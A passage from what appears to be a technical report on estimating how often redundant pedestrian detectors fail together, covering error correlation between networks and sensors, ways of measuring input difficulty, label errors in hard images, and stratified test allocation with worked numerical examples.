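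Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to remove the correlation by penalising two letter-recognition networks during training for making the same mistakes. A strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3 but lowered average accuracy from 91% to 72%. A mild penalty brought the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by nearly one percentage point, but the errors were still clearly dependent.

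*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 language models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same developer.

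These percentages don't measure how often both models are wrong. Two very accurate models could give the same wrong answer every time they both fail, yet rarely fail together. The study, which reports only averages, gives reason to doubt that correlation will fall as networks improve, but it doesn't show that joint failures become more frequent.

### Different sensors, near and far

Using different sensors should help more than using different networks. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from five angles. The average correlation fell to about 0.25, but all five networks were still wrong on the same 3% or so of digits, roughly 30 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

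Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, tested real sensors and, unusually, reported joint misses by condition. They ran one detector on camera images and another on data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They then checked which of 187,544 labelled objects in the nuScenes driving dataset each had found. From their counts we can work out the independence baseline and the correlation at each distance:

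| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Independence baseline | Both miss ÷ baseline | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 1.5 | 0.40 |

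The camera finds two-thirds of the objects that LiDAR misses within 10 metres, but only 6% of those it misses beyond 50 metres. An assessor using the overall figures would expect the camera to find about a fifth of LiDAR's misses, which is too low for a slow shuttle and much too high for a car on a motorway.

In the last two columns, the correlation rises with distance while the ratio to the baseline falls. The ratio falls because it has little room to grow when both detectors fail most of the time. Beyond 50 metres it couldn't exceed 1.3, even if the camera missed everything that LiDAR missed. The rate at which both miss doesn't have this problem, so it is safer to compare across strata.

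Differences between the distance bands account for only about a quarter of the excess over the independence baseline, and the rest arises within the bands. This estimate weights the bands by their shares of the objects, which the overall row implies are roughly 8%, 42%, 29% and 21%, from nearest to farthest. The number of laser pulses an object reflects is probably one factor within the bands. Both detectors missed 82% of the distant pedestrians that returned few pulses, compared with 37% of all pedestrians.

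The overall miss rates are too high to represent those of a finished safety system. The test counts every labelled object equally, including distant ones that a car may not yet need to react to. Cao and colleagues leave out light and weather because they wanted to explain differences between individual objects, and nuScenes records those conditions for whole scenes. Their table can't show whether the camera and LiDAR fail together in the dark or in heavy rain.

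Gottschalk and colleagues also broke their results down by difficulty and found the opposite trend, with lower correlation on harder images. They sorted images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were, measured by how evenly each network spread its probabilities over the possible answers. The correlation was about 1 in the most confident group and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least confident group, where tests still rejected independence.

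A correlation of 1 among easy images may reflect only a handful of errors, some of which could be due to wrong labels. If each network fails on one easy image in 1,000 and the failures always coincide, the joint failure rate is 0.1%. If each fails on half of the hard images with a correlation of 0.25, the joint failure rate is 31%. An assessor who looked for the group with the highest correlation would therefore pick the easy images, where joint failures are much rarer.

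### What models share on each question

The theory treats two networks from one development process as independent once the input is fixed. Researchers can examine this directly in language models, because the same model can answer a question many times. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up.

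They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into the model's average error on that question and the particular answer's departure from that average. The departures behaved as the theory assumes. When two copies of a model answered the same question in the same run, their departures had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03. Independent random sampling should produce this result, so it mainly confirms that nothing else linked the copies.

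Different models' average errors were strongly correlated across the questions, with a mean correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate that number, and measures that limit their influence give about 0.65. Errors were not clearly more alike between models from the same family than between other models.

A model's average error on a question plays a similar role to the difficulty function, except that it can be positive or negative. The correlation between two models' average errors corresponds to the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula. Asking the same model again changes only the random part of its error, so averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by just 1.7% in the median case. If the copies' answers had been right on average for each question, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

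Letting the copies debate their answers for three rounds didn't help much either. The answers moved much closer together, but the shared error barely changed. The results don't show what causes that error. It could come from similar training text or from the questions themselves. The researchers checked the answer key and found that mistakes in it were not the main source.

### From language models to perception

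The nearest equivalent for a perception network is to retrain it from new starting weights. Meding and colleagues found that image classifiers retrained this way still mostly fail on the same images, so extra copies seem to give poor protection there too.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 vision-language models on 20,001 questions about pictures. The average error correlation was 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. All 17 models got the same 1.1% of the questions wrong, although independent errors would almost never have produced even one such question. Like Chen's all-fail results for text, this shows that multiplying individual failure rates can underestimate how often all the models fail together. Bugaud sorted the questions by difficulty only after seeing which models got them right, so an assessor can't use the groups to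 predict which inputs will cause shared failures.

The numbers transfer less well to cars. Language models answering a text question all receive the same words, while a car can carry sensors that respond to different physical signals. The measure that Kim and colleagues used has no useful equivalent for missed pedestrians, because two detectors that both miss a pedestrian always give the same wrong answer. Benchmark questions also have no exposure weights.

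### What to expect before testing

A reasonable estimate of the error correlation between two networks is about 0.6 if they use the same kind of sensor and 0.25 to 0.4 if they use different kinds. These figures come from networks that failed on roughly 10% to 50% of inputs, so they may not hold for a detector that misses 2%, but they are still a more sensible starting point than assuming zero correlation.

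Suppose two such detectors are tested on the same 10,000 images. The assessor should expect about 120 joint misses if the correlation between their misses is 0.6, about 50 if it is 0.25, and 4 if the misses are independent.

Correlations this large also remove most of the saving in test data that makes redundancy attractive to testers. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that even a correlation of 0.01 limits the saving to a factor of 100. At 0.25 the limit is 4, and at 0.6 it is 1.7. Running two separate tests, each at a slightly stricter confidence level, multiplies the data needed by about 2.3, so with a correlation of 0.6, testing the pair directly would take less data.

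The assessor can't avoid this by just assuming a low correlation. For a target of one joint failure in 10,000 inputs, the correlation would have to be no higher than about 0.01 to get most of the benefit of independence. With the method of Gottschalk and colleagues, showing with 99% confidence that the correlation is this low takes about 54,000 inputs even if its true value is zero, more than the 46,000 needed to test the pair directly.

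If detectors that each miss 2% of pedestrians have only a few joint misses in a test of 10,000 images, the networks may be unusually diverse. Before concluding this, the assessor should check how many of the images were hard.

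## Choosing a measure of difficulty

To check how many test images were hard, the assessor needs a practical substitute for the difficulty function. The options are physical conditions such as distance and darkness, human judgements, and the results of other networks. The assessor already has the channels' own results, but using them as the substitute makes the estimate circular.

### Grading images by the channels' own results

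Take the 10,000 images again, of which A misses 200, B misses 200 and both miss 40. The assessor could use these results to pick out the hard images in several ways:

| Images counted as hard | Number | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks miss | 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A misses | 200 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| At least one network misses | 360 | 56% | 56% | 11% | 31% |

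If hard images are defined as those that both networks miss, the joint failure rate among them is 100% for any pair of networks. If they are defined as those that A misses, A's failure rate among them is 100% by definition, and B's 20% is just the beta factor again. A's result also never varies within a stratum, so it can't be correlated with B's there. Within-stratum dependence is then exactly zero, and the assessor might conclude that difficulty accounts for every joint failure, even though any other pair would give the same zero.

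The error correlation in the last row is negative (−0.8) because that group leaves out the images that both networks got right. On most of the remaining images, exactly one network failed. Two independent networks with the same failure rates would show a correlation of −0.98 in this group, so the −0.8 is not evidence that these networks fail together less often than independent ones would.

Strata of this kind also have no usable exposure weights, because the weight of the first group is the share of encounters in which both networks miss, and that share is what the assessor is trying to estimate.

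Ready-made collections of hard images can introduce circularity unnoticed. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. If channel A is a ResNet-50, its failure rate on the collection is largely fixed in advance, but channel B's is not. Sorting images by the channels' own uncertainty, as Gottschalk and colleagues did, is less circular, but it classes an image as easy when a network confidently overlooks a pedestrian in it.

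### Physical conditions

Distance, occlusion, light and weather don't depend on what any network does. They also fit the language of ISO 21448, the safety standard that asks manufacturers to evaluate how a system responds to triggering conditions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) describes these as specific conditions of a scenario that set off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, and treats rain and long distance as potential examples.

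Occlusion is one of the more informative conditions. KITTI, a dataset of German road scenes, labels each pedestrian as fully visible, partly occluded or largely occluded. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues found that a detector missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians and 27% of the largely occluded ones. Where a dataset assigns every pixel to an object, software can identify what is hiding each person. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) uses this to separate pedestrians hidden by objects from those hidden by other pedestrians. It also calculates that a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road needs 22 metres for emergency braking. That would be a sensible boundary between two distance strata, because a joint miss within 22 metres is much more dangerous than one farther away.

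Conditions that sound hard may not be hard for a detector. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a sign-detection system missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day, probably because signs reflect headlights. It missed fewer in heavy snow (0.27%) than in clear weather (0.52%), and the most in fog (0.72%). Datasets rarely record some other conditions that do make detection harder. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors more often miss pedestrians who are seen from the side or have their legs together, as people waiting to cross often do.

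Exposure weights require the same conditions to be measurable in ordinary driving. Light and weather are easy to log. Occlusion is harder to measure, but Onyenweaku and colleagues propose a score that needs no labels. They multiply the height of a pedestrian's box in the image by the smallest distance that a depth network estimates inside the box. For a visible person this product is roughly constant, since people look smaller when they are farther away. If a parked car hides part of the person, the smallest distance is the distance to the car, and the product drops. Given one heavily occluded and one visible pedestrian, the score ranks them correctly about 91% of the time.

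The score can only be computed from a box, however, and a missed pedestrian has no box. Suppose 10% of pedestrians are largely occluded and the rest are visible. If the detector misses 27% of the occluded pedestrians and 3% of the visible ones, only 7.7% of the pedestrians it detects will be largely occluded, so the assessor would give occlusion too little weight unless they corrected for the misses. Distance has the same weakness when it is calculated from the detector's own box, as in Patel and Jung's study. That suits their study of wrong detections, but for misses the distance has to come from the annotations.

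### People and reference models

People notice things that no dataset records, such as a coat that blends into a hedge. They can rate how hard a pedestrian is to see, or the assessor can time how long they take to find the pedestrian. Meding and colleagues showed that people can often tell which images networks will fail on.

Disagreement between people is another signal of difficulty. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined questions about pictures that ten people had each answered. Fewer than half of the ten gave the official answer on 19% of all the questions, but on 66% of those that six AI models all failed. Disagreement therefore tracks shared failure, although some of those failures may only mean that the official answer was debatable. Human ratings are expensive, and they suit cameras better than LiDAR, whose data look nothing like what a person sees.

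Reference models are networks that do the same task but are not among the channels. The share of them that fail on an image is a direct, if rough, estimate of its difficulty. If a tenth of all networks would fail on an image, there is a 35% chance that none of ten reference models will. The image then gets the same difficulty estimate as an easy one, such as an empty road at noon.

Guo's results suggest that this kind of difficulty carries over to other types of model. Of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, 5,735 were misclassified by at least 50 of 66 ordinary classifiers. Another 36 models, trained on much larger or different datasets, classified only 22% of those images correctly. Wrong labels caused about half of their errors, but their accuracy was still only 44% on 444 images whose labels two separate human checks had confirmed.

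The reference models must not be too similar to any one channel. If most of them are retrained copies of A, the hard images will be roughly those that A misses, and the difficulty measure will again be circular.

Another method needs fewer resources and uses the order in which a network learns examples. A network goes through its training images many times, and the images it gets right only late, or never, count as hard. Meding and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that different networks often learn examples in the same order. They also saved their own networks' answers on the test images after every pass, so the method can grade images outside the training data. The network that supplies the order should not be one of the channels.

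### Item response theory

The share of reference models that fail on an input doesn't show which ones failed. Suppose five of ten reference detectors fail on each of two images. The five worst detectors fail on the first image, while a mixture of good and bad ones fail on the second. A reliable channel will probably handle the first image but could well fail on the second.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, can tell these two images apart. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item, here an image, from the full table of passes and failures. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use a common form of the model:

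P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(s − b)))

Here s is the model's ability (usually written θ, a letter already taken by the difficulty function). The other terms belong to the item:

- b is its difficulty. A model whose ability equals b passes half the time if guessing is impossible.
- a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability.
- c is the chance that even a very weak model passes, for example because a stray box lands on the pedestrian.

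If an image has b = 1, a = 2 and c = 0, a model with ability 0 detects the pedestrian 12% of the time, one with ability 1 does so 50% of the time, and one with ability 2 does so 88% of the time. If a were 0.5, the weakest and strongest models would score 38% and 62%, and their results on this image would be weak evidence of which is better. A fitting program searches for the abilities and item values that make the observed results most likely.

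This takes many models. Li, Tang and colleagues had more than 3,000. They found that an earlier method, which estimated up to 15 abilities from 395 models, fitted its data very badly. They also discarded every item that more than 95% of models passed, which makes sense for ranking models. In a test of detectors that each miss 2% of pedestrians, the same rule would discard most of the images, possibly including some that both channels miss.

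An assessor with few models could try to predict an item's difficulty from its content. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) tried this kind of prediction on the criteria used to grade language models' answers. The rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was only 0.38 to 0.48.

Item response theory also assumes local independence, which usually means that once a model's ability is known, its result on one item gives no information about its result on another. The chance of a pattern of passes and failures is then the product of the individual chances. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on more than 4,000 language models and found evidence that results on some questions remained linked.

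Shared difficulty accounts for all of the dependence between two detectors' misses if, once the image's difficulty and both detectors' abilities are known, a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. Whether this condition holds depends heavily on how the analyst measures difficulty.

### How difficulty can absorb dependence

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) studies claims that AI models agree with one another too much. Any such claim needs a null model, which specifies how much agreement to expect if the models are independent. The independence baseline comes from a simple null model that uses only each model's failure rate.

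They took results from two public leaderboards of language models. One had 72 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The other had 451 models answering 11,994 harder questions, typically with ten options each. They measured excess agreement by fitting item response models to each set of results, subtracting the fitted chance of success from each actual result, and correlating the remainders between language models.

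The first experiment compared null models with and without question difficulty. Two measures from earlier work that ignore difficulty, including that of Kim and colleagues, showed strong excess correlation, and so did an item response model in which every question was equally hard. When difficulty could vary between questions, the excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

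The second experiment shows why it is unsafe to conclude that the models were never very dependent and simply found the same questions hard. Jo and colleagues kept difficulty in the null model but changed which models they used to estimate it. When they used only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, the excess correlation between those models was little more than noise. That correlation rose as they added models from other developers.

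The same pattern appeared in a simpler task, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained 57 models of three types, including 40 random forests, which combine many decision trees. Judged on their own, the random forests seemed independent. Correlation appeared once the researchers added the other two types and then 25 artificial models that succeeded at random, regardless of the question.

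The two detectors that missed the same half of the pedestrians in fog are an example. If the assessor estimates difficulty from those two alone, they will rate the images where both missed pedestrians as impossible and the rest of the fog images as easy, and will see no sign that the detectors depend on each other. If other detectors find many of the pedestrians that both missed, those images can't be impossible, and the first two detectors must share a weakness.

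Jo and colleagues prove that, for any joint distribution of passes and failures, some hidden variable makes the models independent once its value is known. In their proof, the hidden variable is the pattern of results itself. With two detectors, it sorts images into four groups: both pass, only A fails, only B fails, and both fail. Results never vary within a group, so they are trivially independent. In practice, as the researchers added more kinds of ability to their item response model, up to 64, the leftover correlations moved towards zero.

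They also prove that varied models and questions make the fit more stable. When all the models are alike, very different sets of difficulty values can fit the data almost equally well.

Based on these results, the paper recommends that analysts choose a diverse and representative set of models and questions. They should use theory rather than the data to decide which null models are reasonable, and say which kinds of agreement the null model may explain away. Then they should compare the results under all the reasonable null models and investigate any disagreement.

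Jo and colleagues followed this advice by fitting two kinds of ability to each leaderboard. For the 72 models, the two abilities collapsed into one that closely tracked overall accuracy, and they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar to reveal their dependence. The 451 models formed two clusters that matched the models' developers more closely than the subjects the models were good at, which Jo and colleagues took as evidence of real shared dependence.

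A safety case depends on the joint failure rate, which is the same whichever null model the analyst picks. A developer who reports that "correlation disappears after adjusting for difficulty" has explained the joint failures without making them less frequent. For example, showing that all 40 pedestrians whom both detectors missed were hard to see does not make those pedestrians any safer.

Excess correlation matters when deciding whether a more diverse channel would help. Suppose the assessor runs ten other camera-based detectors on the 40 images, and all ten miss the pedestrian in 30 of them. Adding any one of the ten as a third channel would leave at least 30 joint failures. The developer would probably gain more from a different type of sensor, or from making the car slow down where people are hard to see. If most of the detectors found the pedestrian in most of the 40 images, the two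 channels would share a weakness that another network could compensate for.

### Wrong labels among the hard images

Some images count as failures for every network because their labels are wrong. Suppose two classifiers each fail on 2% of inputs, independently, so their joint failure rate is 0.04%. If another 0.5% of inputs are mislabeled and both networks classify them correctly, the measured joint failure rate is about 0.54%, more than 13 times the true rate.

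Guo used a human relabelling of ImageNet's validation set to measure how concentrated label errors are among hard images. Of all the original labels, 11.1% were wrong. The share rose to 28% among the images that one ResNet-50 got wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong. These figures imply that every classifier got about 21% of the wrongly labelled images wrong, compared with 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the 1,892 were the kind of image a tester would hope to find, a correctly labelled picture of a single object in which no classifier named anything that was there.

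Meding and colleagues concluded that label errors explain little of why some images are misclassified by every network. But they used a program to find wrong labels, and it probably missed many. Guo required only four models to fail on an image, which left 10.8% of the images, and people judged 41% of those images' labels wrong.

In pedestrian detection, label errors can make the estimated rate of joint failure too low or too high. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate four datasets and found that missing labels were the most common error. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose by 60%, but most of the additions were small or lay in regions that the original annotators had deliberately left out. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with high confidence, missing labels amounted to only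 2.4% of the original total. If a pedestrian has no label and both detectors miss them, the test doesn't count the joint failure. A badly placed box can add a false joint failure, because two detectors that locate the person correctly may both fail to match it.

To check the answer key for their Fermi questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of the 529 questions because the models' estimates were close together but differed from the official answer by a factor of about 30 or more. The researchers could independently check the answers to four of these, and the models were right each time. Most of the other flagged questions were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the models' typical shared error by only about 5%.

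This rule is useful for finding suspicious answers but not for deleting them, because models that share a misconception also agree with each other and disagree with the answer key. An assessor who automatically removed every flagged input could remove real joint failures along with the false ones.

People therefore have to check the images, using a procedure that does not favour the networks. Rechecking only the joint failures would favour them, because corrections could only lower the joint failure rate. The assessor should mix the joint failures with images on which one or both networks passed, and hide the networks' results from the annotators.

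In Guo's work, measured accuracy on a collection of hard images depended on the scoring rule. Accepting the corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy by 8.0 percentage points. Accepting only the corrected labels raised it by 1.0 point, because the model lost credit for answers that matched a wrong original label.

Annotators shouldn't see a suggested answer either. Penquitt and colleagues asked at least 11 people about each object and found that people tend to accept a suggestion when they are unsure, though the effect was weak or absent for KITTI. An assessor can also check how reliable the annotators are by adding images whose correct label is already known. Guo's single annotator never rejected a correct label but missed 4 of 14 wrong ones.

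Replacing human annotators with AI models is risky, because the models may make the same mistakes as the channels. On ImageNet-A, a human annotator found 14 wrong labels, and two recent vision-language models together caught only one of them. For road scenes, later frames of the video are a better aid to annotators, because the car was closer to the pedestrian by then.

Some images will stay unclear. If annotators confirm 26 of the 40 joint misses, reject 8 and can't decide on 6, the assessor should report a joint failure rate between 0.26% and 0.32%, before allowing for sampling error.

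### Checking a measure before using it

A usable measure has to be defined without the channels, and the assessor must be able to find out how common each level of difficulty is in real driving. Both points can be checked before any testing:

| Measure | Defined without the channels? | Source of exposure weights |
|---|---|---|
| Light and weather | Yes | Vehicle logs |
| Distance and occlusion | Yes, if taken from annotations | Labelled sample of recordings, or automatic scores corrected for misses |
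| Human ratings | Yes, if raters don't see the channels' results | Ratings of a sample of recordings |
| Reference models, with or without item response theory | Yes, if none is close to a channel | Labelled sample of recordings |
| Learning order | Yes, if another network supplies it | Labelled sample of recordings |

Failure rates should also rise from the measure's easy strata to its hard ones. The assessor can check this with reference models or a small pilot set before running the channels on the main test. Redrawing the strata after seeing the main results would bring back the circularity. A measure that fails this check still gives a valid overall rate, because the exposure weights add up correctly for any strata. But it won't show which strata need the most test images; in the traffic-sign study, for example, extra night images would have been wasted.

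Finally, the grading should depend little on which reference models are used. To check this, the assessor can split the reference models into two groups, have each group grade every image, and count the images that the two groups place in different strata. Jo and colleagues' second experiment suggests splitting the models by developer rather than at random, because a random split puts similar models in both groups and makes the grading look more stable than it is. If many images change strata, using fewer, broader strata will help.

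You can combine two good measures, for example by dividing night images into near and far. But each division leaves fewer images in each stratum, and a test with only 40 joint misses can't support many divisions.

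## Sampling and estimating joint failure stratum by stratum

A test yields more joint misses if it includes a larger share of hard images than ordinary driving does. The raw totals then overstate how often the networks fail together, but weighting each stratum by how often it occurs in ordinary driving can correct this.

### The procedure

Before anyone sees how the channels performed, the assessor writes a rule that assigns every encounter to exactly one stratum. Conditions overlap, so the rule needs an order of precedence. For example, it could classify any encounter in dense fog as fog, then any remaining encounter in heavy rain as rain, and the rest as night or day.

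The exposure weights usually come from vehicle recordings, and the vehicles need not carry the networks under test. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW validated a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. BMW used data from customers' cars to estimate how often each condition occurs. Those cars typically have older sensors, so BMW tested the new sensors with development cars and, for rare situations, on a test track.

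Within each stratum, the test images should be a random sample of those the car would encounter there. In one of BMW's illustrative examples, engineers re-enact a partly blocked lane 1,000 times and draw the speed, angle and position for each run from the distribution seen in customers' cars. If they used one convenient speed for every run, they would estimate the failure rate at that speed instead of the rate across the stratum.

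Testers also need to find encounters without relying on the channels. If they search recordings for images in which some detector reported a pedestrian, the test will leave out the joint failures, where every detector missed the person.

Both networks then process the same images. For each stratum s, the assessor counts the joint failures x_s among n_s test inputs, and estimates the joint failure rate in use as

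J = Σ w_s (x_s / n_s)

where w_s is the exposure weight. If the weights are right and the sampling within each stratum is random, this estimate is correct on average, however the assessor draws the strata and however many inputs each one receives. Those choices affect only its precision.

### An example with four strata

The counts below are again illustrative, for a car that drives mostly by day.

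| Stratum | Exposure weight | Tests | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Joint failure rate | Contribution per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.900 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0.02% | 180 |
| Night | 0.080 | 5,000 | 150 | 150 | 5 | 0.1% | 80 |
| Heavy rain | 0.019 | 3,000 | 240 | 210 | 30 | 1% | 190 |
| Dense fog | 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 300 | 30% | 300 |
| All | 1 | 19,000 | 990 | 910 | 337 | | 750 |

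The last column is the weight times the joint failure rate. Its sum is the overall joint failure rate, 0.00075, or 750 per million encounters. Dividing 337 by 19,000 would give 1.8%, which is 24 times too high because the test contains so much fog. Fog makes up 0.1% of encounters but accounts for 40% of the joint failures.

Weighting each network's own misses in the same way gives failure rates of 1.34% for A and 1.32% for B. The independence baseline is therefore 0.000177, and the networks fail together 4.2 times as often as that. Their error correlation is only about 0.044. The beta factor relative to A is 5.6% overall, so B catches about 94% of the pedestrians whom A misses. In fog the beta factor is 60%, so B catches only 40% of those A misses there.

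The excess over the baseline splits into 0.000317 from between-stratum dependence and 0.000257 from within-stratum dependence. Nearly a third of the within-stratum excess comes from rain and a similar share from fog, and the counts for both are large enough to be reliable. The networks jointly missed 30 rain images, compared with about 17 expected under independence, and 300 fog images, compared with about 225 expected.

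The largest part, 0.00009, comes from daytime, but it is based on two joint misses, and we would expect one if the networks failed independently. Two or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the daytime data give no real evidence that the networks share a weakness by day.

### How precise the estimate is

The strata are sampled separately, so their variances add:

Var(J) = Σ w_s² j_s(1 − j_s) / n_s

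Here j_s is the true joint failure rate in the stratum, which the assessor estimates as x_s / n_s. In the example, the standard error of J is 137 per million, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 480 to 1,020 per million.

Daytime accounts for 86% of the variance, although its joint failure rate is the lowest of the four strata. Each joint miss by day adds 90 per million to the estimate, because 10,000 images represent 90% of all driving, while each one in fog adds only 1 per million. A third joint miss by day would have raised the estimated overall rate to 840 per million, while one more in fog would have raised it to 751.

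Most of the variance comes from only two joint misses, so a symmetrical interval is a crude approximation. A gamma interval, which epidemiologists use for weighted sums of rare counts, runs from about 500 to 1,190 per million. Its upper end, which matters more for a safety argument, is noticeably higher than the symmetrical interval's.

### Where to spend the tests

Adding one test input to a stratum that already has n_s of them reduces the variance by w_s² j_s(1 − j_s) / [n_s(n_s + 1)]. In the example, one more daytime image would help nearly eight times as much as one more fog image. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that always adding the next input where it helps most gives the best possible allocation for any total. The result is close to a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

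n_s ∝ w_s √(j_s(1 − j_s))

The rule assigns more tests to strata that are common or whose results vary a lot. It assigns 72% of the tests to daytime, 14% to night, 11% to rain and 3% to fog, which is still 26 times fog's share of driving.

The same 19,000 tests could go to the strata in several ways:

| Allocation | Day | Night | Rain | Fog | Standard error of overall rate, per million | 95% margin for the rate in fog |
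|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to exposure | 17,100 | 1,520 | 361 | 19 | 186 | ±21 points |
| Equal | 4,750 | 4,750 | 4,750 | 4,750 | 190 | ±1.3 points |
| Worked example | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 137 | ±2.8 points |
| Lowest variance | 13,736 | 2,729 | 2,040 | 495 | 128 | ±4.0 points |
| 900 in fog, rest for lowest variance | 13,435 | 2,669 | 1,996 | 900 | 128 | ±3.0 points |

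Testing mainly by day suits an estimate of the overall rate, but measuring how the pair performs in fog requires tests in fog. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimising the tests for one average can leave few for groups that matter for safety, and they advise setting a minimum number of tests for each stratum.

The assessor can choose based on the decision each number will inform. If a regulator may forbid driving in fog, or if the car may later move to a foggier region, the rate in fog needs its own margin of error. A margin of 3 percentage points takes about 900 images. The assessor reserves those images first and divides the rest of the sample by Neyman's rule. As the last row shows, this barely affects the overall estimate.

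The conflict is worse when few images can be tested. With only 2,000 images, reserving 900 for fog would raise the standard error of the overall rate from 394 to 517 per million. But even the lower figure is more than half the overall rate, so a test of that size can't estimate that rate precisely. It can measure the rate in fog well, which would probably be a better use of it.

Test inputs also differ in cost. Morikawa and colleagues divide each stratum's share of the tests by √c_s, where c_s is the cost of one input in that stratum. If fog encounters on a test track cost 25 times as much as recorded daytime ones, the ratio of fog tests to daytime tests would be a fifth of what the basic rule gives.

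### Allocating before the rates are known

Neyman's rule depends on the joint failure rates that the test is meant to estimate. A small pilot test can provide initial estimates, but these can be badly wrong when failures are rare. A pilot with 500 daytime images has a 90% chance of containing no joint failure. If it contains none, the estimated daytime variance is zero, and the rule assigns no further tests to daytime, the stratum that should receive 72% of them.

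Morikawa and colleagues simulated this problem with five strata whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. When they set the allocation from a small pilot, the mean squared error of the final estimate was 4 to 38 times as large as with the ideal allocation. Updating the estimates after every test raised this to 5 to 79 times. When every stratum got the same number of tests, the mean squared error was only 1.4 to 1.5 times as large as with the ideal allocation.

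Their own method, TS-Neyman, also updates after every test, but it draws each stratum's variance at random from the values that are plausible given the data so far. A stratum with few tests has a wide range of plausible values, so it sometimes draws a high one and gets another test. This kept the squared error within about 15% of the ideal. Daytime joint failures in the example are a hundred times rarer than the rarest errors in that simulation, so trusting a pilot is even riskier there.

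A simpler approach uses the two networks' individual failure rates, which the assessor can measure roughly with even a modest pilot. The assessor multiplies the two rates within each stratum and uses the product in Neyman's rule in place of the joint failure rate. This gives shares of 68%, 18%, 11% and 3%, and a standard error within 1% of the best achievable. The product usually underestimates joint failure, but that matters much less here because the rule takes the product's square root and uses only the ratios between strata.

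Confidence scores are a riskier guide to how many labels each stratum needs. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose which AI answers people should check when an automatic judge has already scored them all. They divided the answers into strata by score and used the judge's confidence to decide how many to label in each. Compared with labelling in proportion to stratum size, this lowered the squared error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, but the change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

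In the worst case, the judge's confidence was close to certainty for the highest-scoring answers, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5, but people rejected 23% of the answers in it. A detector that is wrong with high confidence about an empty-looking street would mislead an assessor in the same way.

Liu, Zou and colleagues' conclusion that proportional sampling is a good starting point doesn't transfer well to joint failures, because unequal allocation helps more when the standard deviation differs more between strata. In the four-stratum example, the standard deviation is 32 times as large in fog as by day, and proportional sampling would need about twice as many tests as the best allocation for the same precision.

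A pilot can also distort the reported uncertainty. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used the same pilot labels to set the allocation and estimate the result, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. An assessor can avoid this by leaving the pilot labels out of the final estimate.

### When a stratum has no joint failures

If the table's rates are the true ones, the pair in the example fails together on 0.02% of daytime encounters. A new sample of 10,000 daytime images would then have a 14% chance of containing no joint failures. In that case, the overall estimate would be 570 per million, and daytime would add nothing to the estimated variance. The standard error would fall from 137 to 52 per million, and the 95% interval would end at about 670, below the true rate of 750.

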